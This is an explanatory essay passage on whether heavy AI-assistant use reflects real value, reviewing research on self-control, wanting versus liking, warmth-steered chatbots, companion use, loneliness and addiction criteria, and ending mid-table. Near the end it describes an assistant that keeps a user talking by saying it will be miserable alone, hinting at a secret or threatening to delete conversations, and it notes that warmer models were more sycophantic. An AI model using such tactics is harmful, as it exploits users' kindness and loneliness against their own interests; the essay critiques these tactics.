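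An assistant normally waits for the user to type, which gives the user's far-sighted side a chance to step in after each reply. A follow-up offer may take that chance away. If each suggested question independently has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive side, the chance that at least one of three will is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A company that tests how many suggestions to show would learn which number keeps users talking longest, but users may not want to talk for that long.

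### How much of this applies to assistants

No published experiment appears to measure what share of AI assistant use comes from self-control problems. The 31% figure is for social media apps in 2020 and is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

The closest work is a theoretical paper, *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026), which models a junior researcher who chooses between quick results and a longer project, with or without AI. Resisting an immediate reward takes effort, which rises with the square of the reward forgone. Suppose that a quick result is worth 1 now, the longer project is worth 2 later, and either has a 50% chance of success without AI and an 80% chance with it. After subtracting the effort of resisting the quick result, doing the longer project alone is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5² = 0.75 if AI is unavailable. If AI is available, doing the longer project alone is worth only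 0.5 × 2 − 0.8² = 0.36, because the expected immediate reward the researcher must resist rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

AI can therefore make someone worse off even if they never use it. A student who writes every essay unaided may find the work harder because they know an assistant could finish it quickly. But in other cases in the same model, AI encourages people to build skills they would otherwise have neglected.

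The share of unwanted use could be higher for assistants than for social media for several reasons. The student's use follows the same pattern as the example with 5 now and 8 tomorrow, and there is some evidence that the later harm is real. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who took direct answers from AI persisted less afterwards. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes chess students who could reveal good moves whenever they liked. They used this help in ways that made the exercises too easy to learn from, and many said they enjoyed the training less.

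Emotional use may carry more risk than practical use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 adults and found that their motives for using AI, especially emotional ones, predicted problematic use a year later. Among the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), those who felt dependent on chatbots used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length was a weaker sign of dependence. If this is true in general, a company could shorten its sessions and still have more and more users who want to cut down.

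Experiments also suggest that personal conversations with AI make people want more of them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when they turned personal.

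This looks like habit formation, though it may be closer to learning. People who had first wanted a human later rated the AI's emotional support about as highly as people who had chosen the AI expected to rate it. Someone who uses a product more after finding it better than expected is choosing well. To find a self-control problem, researchers would have had to ask participants whether they wanted to limit the conversations.

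Other evidence points to weaker habits. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Zhao and colleagues paid people to take a two-week break from AI, and ChatGPT records showed no significant lasting drop in use afterward. By contrast, the payments for using social media less had effects for at least six weeks.

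General assistants also have features that discourage endless use. Many tasks end once the user has the recipe or working program they wanted. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that providers cap the number of prompts, and that long conversations use up the allowance faster. Companion apps, by contrast, are designed around an ongoing relationship. The unwanted share is therefore probably below 31% for use like the programmer's, but it could be as high or higher for late-night companionship.

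To repeat the limit experiment with assistants, researchers would need to let participants limit particular hours or kinds of conversation, because a daily cap on minutes would treat an afternoon of coding and a conversation at one in the morning alike. Researchers could test individual features in the same way. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to be without it, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to keep it. Letting users choose each morning whether to turn off follow-up suggestions for the evening would show whether those suggestions are addictive or merely engaging.

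## Wanting and liking

A person with present bias who stays for another hour with an assistant may be making a mistake, but they enjoy the hour. Other people may keep opening an app they enjoy less than they used to. Psychologists describe this as a gap between liking, the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts, and wanting, the motivation to seek or continue it. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, the two should generally rise and fall together, and addiction is the most prominent exception.

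### Separate systems in the brain

The first evidence that wanting and liking have different causes came from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they began with the view, common in the 1980s, that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. To test this view, researchers needed a sign of pleasure other than a rat's choices. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

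Blocking dopamine didn't reduce the lip-licking, as it should have if dopamine produced pleasure. Rats that lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate, drank or went after any other reward by themselves, yet they reacted normally to a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

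Liking seems to depend on a much smaller circuit than wanting. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a few "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify pleasure, and suggests their fragility may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

People show the same split. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and called both worthless. They often insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. So they revealed a preference for something that gave them no pleasure they could detect.

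Cues help explain how wanting can increase independently of liking. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to cues they associate with it, and this sensitivity can last for years. The desire comes in bursts when a cue appears, even if the drug has become less enjoyable. Food cues have a milder effect. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* notes that they can make people eat more tasty food without a proportional rise in enjoyment.

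For the lonely person who talks to an assistant every evening, the cue might be a notification or the hour when they usually chat. The drug studies show that wanting and liking can separate, but they don't show that assistants cause this. Even with heroin, only 25–40% of people who try it become addicted.

### Choosing and experiencing

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a similar contrast between two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in a choice, which economists infer from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. If u(t) is how good a person feels at time t, the experienced utility of an episode lasting until T is the sum over all its moments:

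∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

Wanting and liking can also differ for reasons other than dopamine. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. A user who remembers a dull two-hour chat by its affectionate last minute could make the same mistake.

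These findings cast doubt on premise 2, the step from preference to welfare. Choice follows wanting, so it is good evidence of pleasure only where wanting and liking are correlated. Premise 1 is unaffected, because the cocaine users did reveal a preference. Premise 3 already allows for an exception in addiction, but the problem for the argument is more serious if wanting and liking also diverge in ordinary users.

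Pleasure isn't all that matters. The programmer wants working code, and a drop in enjoyment would be weak evidence of whether the assistant is worth using. A desire theorist might say that getting what you want is good for you whether or not you like it. But Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" is narrower than ordinary desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* separates a desire with a conscious goal from an urge that depends more on cues. Such an urge can persist in someone who sincerely wants to quit, and a desire theorist has little reason to count satisfying it as a benefit.

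### Four weeks with a warmer model

The most direct test with AI is a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. Relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have personal experiences and showed interest in the user. Relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

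A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector" v, a direction in those numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely. At one layer of the model, they replaced the usual numbers h with

h + λv.

λ took five values, from −1 (the coldest version) to +1 (the warmest), with 0 as the ordinary model. Steered models changed little when users asked them to act differently, whereas models that were only instructed to be warm or cold often did change. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at λ = 0.28.

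The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose each person's version, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

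| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
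| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | 5.8 points, allowing for answers at the start | Asked only at the start and end |

People found a moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) most engaging and became most attached to it. The warmest version put some of them off. A company that adjusted warmth to maximize engagement would therefore end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so flattery may explain part of the effect.

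Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection, or on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

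In the single-session group, the model's warmth had no significant effect on people's intentions a month later. This suggests that one pleasant conversation isn't enough to create lasting demand. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so differences between the groups are weaker evidence than differences between versions of the model.

### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each person, one for how likeable and engaging they found the model and one for how sad they were when the week's conversations ended.

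| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the model more while liking it less fit what the researchers call a dependency profile. That is a large share for an ordinary sample, but the table also gives some support to premise 2. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would fit the profile. The actual figure is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together.

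Wanting and liking moved together only loosely. Wanting rose for 77% of the people whose liking rose and for 56% of those whose liking fell, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to rise when liking rose as when liking fell. By the standard of Zuckerberg's nine-to-one odds, a rise in wanting is weak evidence of a rise in liking.

Relationship-seeking versions made the dependency profile more common, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 21% of people using the colder versions had the profile, which fits the overall figures, the calculation is:

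- The odds with a colder version are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
- The odds with a warmer version are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- The probability with a warmer version is 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254.
- The difference is 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person has the profile. This number depends on how common the profile is to begin with. If only 2% of people had it, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case for about every 180 people. Personal conversations with a warm model, the combination closest to the lonely person's evenings, had one extra case for every 11 people compared with policy debates with a cold model.

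### Was it really wanting?

The researchers set how much participants used the model and paid them for their time, so the trial can't show that anyone chose more of something they liked less. Its main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," but people can feel sad at the end of a good holiday without any urge to extend it. Robinson and Berridge's cocaine users showed almost the reverse pattern. They kept pressing the button but reported no feelings about it.

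The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. By then the question had become one about a permanent ending, which may explain part of the rise. This matters less when comparing versions, because everyone faced the same ending.

Stated intentions are closer to wanting, but people often don't do what they say they will. The trial did include one real choice. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, but on average people were no more likely to do so with a warm version than with a cold one.

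The fall in liking was modest too. Engagement with the relationship-seeking versions dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points out of 100 between the first session and the twentieth. Over the same period, engagement with the relationship-avoiding versions rose by nearly 4 points. More than half of the narrowing between them therefore came from people growing to like the colder versions, not from losing interest in the friendlier ones. This suggests that first impressions are a poor basis for judging assistants.

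Helpfulness ratings held up better than enjoyment ratings, so people may have kept using the assistant for practical help after the novelty wore off, as they do with any good tool. That would be a defence of heavy use, but it can't explain why warmth increased their attachment, since the warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones.

A better defence compares the model to a friend. The excitement of a new friendship fades while the attachment grows, and nobody calls this dependency. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* gives the comparison some support. It describes a study led by Aalto University, covering two years, in which relationships with AI companions seemed to follow the familiar stages of close human ones.

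Kirk and colleagues answer that people in a healthy friendship come to feel better understood, but in their trial the sense of connection and understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models. This reply is reasonable but not decisive. People with warm versions still felt much better understood on average than people with cold ones, and at the rate the gap was closing, it would have lasted for months. Four weeks of short, compulsory chats may also be too little for a friendship to develop.

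The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that warmth increases attachment and intentions without improving well-being within a month. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users come to want an assistant more while liking it less, and it provides no evidence about whether they would act on this.

### A year with an AI companion

Longer studies observe people who chose to use AI for company, and lonely people may be more likely to make that choice. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, as the argument from heavy use predicts, but the roughly 12% of people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being.

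In the model that allows the link between intensity of use and well-being to differ between the two groups, more intensive use went with higher well-being only among users who weren't seeking companionship. Their well-being was 0.30 points higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity. Among those seeking companionship, the difference was about zero (0.30 − 0.31). Companionship use also didn't appear to make up for having few close friends or relatives.

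Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the companions cause harm, which the data can't establish.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. More intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the follow-up, but it did predict more intensive use and more companionship. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

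The link between chatbot use and well-being through time with other people is small. At the follow-up, chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each standard deviation of time in person was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplied together, these give a reduction in well-being of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured time in person only in the second survey, together with well-being, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. About 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. A statistical correction helps with this but can't rule out bias.

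Evidence from more frequent surveys is mixed. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later disconnection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls the study exploratory, and the measure that suggests harm is the less stable of the two.

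An experiment in France avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. These participants also ate dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment is one of the largest of its kind, with 12,365 participants.

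Participants also rated the conversations as enjoyable, even though the conversations left them worse off. A company that measured pleasure during chats would therefore have missed the harm, as would one that counted minutes. Kahneman's sum would reflect the harm only if it covered the whole month and included the dinners. However, researchers asked the participants to have these conversations, and people who would have started them anyway may respond differently.

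Some shorter studies are more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This needn't conflict with the French result, since a conversation can make someone less lonely that evening even if many such evenings leave them with less company.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting with a fellow student reduced loneliness among first-year university students. Texting with a chatbot eased negative mood but not loneliness. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that feeling less lonely may depend on being able to care for someone else, not just being cared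 for. If they are right, making an assistant warmer would do little to reduce loneliness, which fits what Kirk and colleagues found.

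## When heavy use counts as addiction

In the trial of relationship-seeking models, 23% of people came to want the model more while liking it less. A clinician would need to know much more before calling any of them addicted. Economists call products addictive if they form habits and tempt people to use them more than they planned. Premise 3 depends on the narrower clinical meaning, because it makes addiction an exception that critics have to demonstrate.

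### What the criteria require

The psychologist Mark Griffiths divides behavioural addiction into six components, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, apply to chatbots:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect.
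- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with the rest of their life.
- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, recognises gaming disorder. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people with the disorder have impaired control over gaming, increasingly put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair their family life, work, education or another important area, normally for at least 12 months. *Increasing important roles of child and adolescent psychiatrists* gives the fuller wording, which allows marked distress in place of impairment, and a shorter period if symptoms are severe. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations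 in ICD-11* explains that the ICD-11 defines gambling disorder by the same three features.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, puts gambling disorder in the same chapter as addictions to alcohol and other drugs. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* quotes the manual's reason, that gambling activates "reward systems similar to those activated by drugs of abuse."

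| | Griffiths | ICD-11 gaming disorder | DSM-5 gambling disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Relapse | Impaired control | Repeated failed attempts to cut down or stop |
| Place in the person's life | Salience | Priority over other interests and daily activities | Preoccupation |
| Damage | Conflict | Continuing despite negative consequences | Losing or risking a relationship, job or opportunity; relying on others for money |
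| Other signs | Mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal | None | Gambling when distressed, needing to bet more, restlessness when cutting down, chasing losses, lying |
| Needed | All six | All three, with significant impairment or distress | Four of the nine signs within 12 months, with significant impairment or distress |

None of these definitions sets a number of hours. Tolerance comes closest, but it means needing more for the same effect, and it isn't sufficient in any of them. A gambler could show four of the DSM-5's signs without ever trying to stop or losing anything, so the diagnosis depends largely on the separate requirement of impairment or distress. Some of the other signs barely distinguish addicts from enthusiasts. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* notes that gamers with and without a disorder both say they play to escape negative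 emotions.

Neither manual lists a disorder of chatbot use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) proposes provisional criteria: loss of control, impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. For now, anyone who calls a chatbot user addicted is arguing by analogy with gambling or gaming.

### The keen and the addicted

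People can spend most of their waking hours on something and thrive. In 2007, the psychologists John Charlton and Ian Danforth surveyed players of an online game to distinguish addiction from high engagement. They found that thinking about the game a lot, getting a thrill from it and wanting to play more were associated with both, so they called these signs peripheral. The core signs of addiction were conflict, withdrawal, relapse and letting the game take over one's behaviour. A player with many peripheral signs and few core ones is highly engaged but not addicted. Researchers still use the distinction. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, for example, compares core and peripheral criteria across five scales.

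A programmer who keeps an assistant open for nine hours a day has most of the peripheral signs of addiction. They think about it on the way to work, use it for more tasks every month and enjoy it when it works well. They may get irritable during an outage, which resembles withdrawal, but a carpenter whose saw broke would be irritable too. If they close the laptop at six and their health and family are fine, they meet none of the three gaming disorder criteria as applied to assistants. If they work until two in the morning and their marriage is failing, but they worked just as late before they had an assistant, the problem is probably overwork.

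The lonely person could be addicted or not. Suppose one talks to an assistant for three hours every evening, but sees a sister on Sundays and skips the chat whenever a friend calls. Another also talks for three hours, but has deleted the app four times, no longer answers a sister's calls and is about to lose a job for arriving late. The second pattern would fit the gaming criteria after a year, or sooner if it was severe. The company's logs might show less use by the second person, because they went weeks without the app after deleting it.

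Addiction is harder to judge in someone who had no friends when they started. Both manuals require the activity to cause the impairment or distress, and an isolated person's life may look impaired with or without the activity.

Serious harm can also occur with moderate use. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He was much worse off than the programmer, though he used ChatGPT for less than a quarter as many hours. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two caring, sisterly figures, and he improved over the next ten days. Because he improved so quickly, this may have been closer to infatuation than addiction. A single case also can't show how common such trouble is.

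### People who say they can't stop

Shen and colleagues studied accounts by people who felt addicted. They searched 14 forums on Reddit and analysed 334 posts and comments in which users described their own addictive use of chatbots. Three patterns emerged:

| Pattern | Entries | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Lived in invented stories, often with favourite characters |
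| Pseudosocial companionship | 86 | Treated the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Kept asking one question after another |

The other 110 entries had no clear type. In all three patterns, users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. Salience here includes letting chatbots take over one's behaviour, which is a core sign of addiction, so a majority may have described at least one core sign. But conflict, relapse and withdrawal each appeared in a minority of entries, even though the writers thought they were addicted. The true shares are probably higher, since people don't list every symptom in a Reddit post. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction,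 their counts can't be used to estimate how common it is among users in general.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) inferred signs of addiction from the text of far more posts, 248,830 from seven Reddit communities. It most often linked AI romantic partners to mood modification (38%). Disruption of daily life was more common with chatbots acting as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). These are correlations, and people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach. Still, the findings are a reason to look for addiction beyond users with romantic companions.

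Knowing that a chatbot is artificial may not protect people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. Many knew that the companion was artificial and still felt guilt or grief over it.

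Golberg (2026), in *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole*, reports that people who can't give up chatbots are joining Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. Joining a meeting is also a choice, and it reveals a preference for using the assistant less.

### Heavy users at OpenAI and MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared "power users" of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. A power user was anyone who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Neither group was selected for feeling addicted. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

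Automated classifiers searched conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Power users showed every kind of cue more often than the random sample did. But among about 6,000 power users, most showed any given cue rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. This suggests that most of the heaviest users had no intense emotional bond with the product, which supports the defender of heavy use. It doesn't show whether they had lost control of their use or were neglecting other things.

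*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in full on a trial the same team ran. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

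After adjustment for their earlier scores, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month with higher scores for emotional dependence (coefficient 0.10), problematic use (0.04) and loneliness (0.03), and socialised less (−0.05). In the top tenth by time spent, socialising fell, while dependence and problematic use rose.

The researchers randomly assigned voices and topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so these findings are correlations. People who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. With time held constant, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so holding time constant removes part of the voice's effect. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people better or worse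 off.

Even heavy use in the trial was light by most standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. After the first week, the average score for problematic use was 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours, and it would probably have missed addiction that takes a year to develop. Fang and colleagues caution against judging by time alone, citing research in which intensely involved gamers did better than lonely gamers who played more casually.

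### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) rejects the idea of ChatGPT addiction. It argues that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impairment before they call a behaviour addictive, and that studies of chatbots had not provided it. Researchers had nonetheless developed at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. New technologies have often set off moral panics, and a mistaken label can lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

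Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 review of 12 studies for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the team found people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't establish a distinct addiction. The studies also don't establish attachment in the psychological sense, which would mean wanting to stay close to the chatbot, turning to it in distress, using it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffering when separated from it. The review isn't exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct how they selected the studies because the original search records were lost.

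The scales used to measure problematic AI use are the weakest part of the research. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) screened 1,664 records for *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* and found 37 studies of such use. Almost all relied on surveys, most of them conducted only once. Seventeen came from China, and 20 sampled university students. Some scales treat agreement with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" as a sign of dependence, although many satisfied users would agree. One study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Depression was consistently associated with compulsive use, but it's unclear from these studies which caused the other. Dagnino and colleagues warn that much supposed dependence may be sensible delegation, like relying on a calculator.

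The sceptics are right about the scales, but their case is weaker if they mean that nobody is addicted. The Reddit accounts describe failed attempts to quit and damage to school and relationships, the kind of evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found missing. The accounts come from a self-selected group and no clinician has confirmed them, but showing that a problem exists doesn't require a representative sample. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, favour an addiction framework partly because intensive use may destabilise people vulnerable to psychosis.

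Dagnino and colleagues add that criteria for gambling addiction may miss some problems with chatbots. Unlike a gambling machine, a chatbot can adapt to the user's mood and simulate understanding. Someone might gradually come to prefer a chatbot to other people without showing tolerance or withdrawal. A standard checklist could therefore overlook some lonely people, as well as flagging too many programmers.

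### How checklists inflate the numbers

Surveys of chatbot addiction often report alarming figures. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns. The survey also found failed attempts to cut down (66%) and students who kept relying on AI even though they knew it was hurting their studies. Vasiliu also warns that this research risks being circular, because researchers adapt questions about smartphones or social media to chatbots, then treat agreement as evidence that chatbot addiction exists.

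A low threshold also risks counting ordinary users as addicted. In the baseline survey for the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 84% of phone users often showed at least one moderate sign of addiction. The longer the list of signs, the more likely a user is to show at least one. If each of nine signs applied independently to 20% of ordinary users, 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, would have at least one, but only about 2% would have five or more. Real signs tend to occur together, which would narrow the gap, but the choice of threshold would still matter a lot.

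Even an accurate questionnaire exaggerates a rare condition. Suppose that 3% of an assistant's users are addicted, and that a questionnaire gives the right answer for 90% of people who are addicted (its sensitivity) and 90% of people who aren't (its specificity). Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | Addicted | Not addicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| Negative | 3 | 873 | 876 |
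| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 124 positives, about 22%, are true cases. A survey that counted every positive as a case would put the addiction rate among users at 12.4%, about four times the true rate.

If the 124 people who tested positive took a second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 24 true cases and 10 false ones would remain, so 71% of the positives would be real. Evidence of damage to the person's life could serve as the second test. It should preferably come from someone other than the user, because people who exaggerate on one questionnaire may exaggerate on the next.

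We don't know how accurate the questionnaire is, though the example assumes we do. To measure its accuracy, researchers would have to compare its results with an agreed diagnosis, and there isn't one for chatbot addiction. The 3% is invented for the same reason.

### Harm without addiction

Premise 3, that addiction is the exception among heavy users, is probably true. The criteria require both impaired control and serious damage, and even the survey in Zimbabwe, where failed attempts to cut down were common, found addictive patterns in only a third of students. Accepting the premise is still a judgement, since nobody has measured how many heavy users would meet criteria as strict as those for gaming. CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026) presents an academic's view that a significant amount of data shows heavy chatbot use leading to addiction-like behaviour, but most of the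 data show only that the two are correlated.

But a person who isn't addicted may still be worse off. Clinicians set a high threshold for diagnosing addiction because a diagnosis can bring treatment and stigma, so that threshold is a poor test of whether a product is good for people. The student who hands in an assistant's essays has no cravings and could stop tomorrow, but may learn very little from the course. Compulsion can't explain the loneliness in the French experiment either, because researchers had asked participants to have the conversations.

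A company could make a million users slightly lonelier without addicting any of them. Under premise 3, it could still count all of their use as success, as long as it had manipulated nobody.

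## When use is produced by manipulation

Under Premise 3, manipulation, like addiction, is an exception to the rule that use shows value. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

Suppose the lonely person types "good night" at eleven. An assistant that wishes them good night serves them well. If it mentions that they haven't set the alarm they were worried about, that is persuasion, because it gives them a true and relevant reason to stay another minute. Threatening to delete their saved conversations would be coercion, because it would penalize them for leaving. If the assistant replies that it will be miserable alone, that is manipulation, because it uses their kindness and tells them nothing true that bears on whether to go to bed.

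### What makes influence manipulative

Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls this the most influential view in the field, but notes that it handles guilt trips badly, since people often recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway. Others define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This is too broad, because a friendly tone of voice also bypasses reason and is usually harmless. Manipulation can also be defined as exploiting a weakness, which fits guilt trips well. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness, since the politeness that keeps someone chatting with an assistant late at night is a virtue in most of their life.

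For AI systems, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks the idea into four parts that an outsider can examine separately. Here they are applied to an assistant that answers "good night" with a hint that it has a secret to tell:

| Part | What to ask | The hint of a secret |
|---|---|---|
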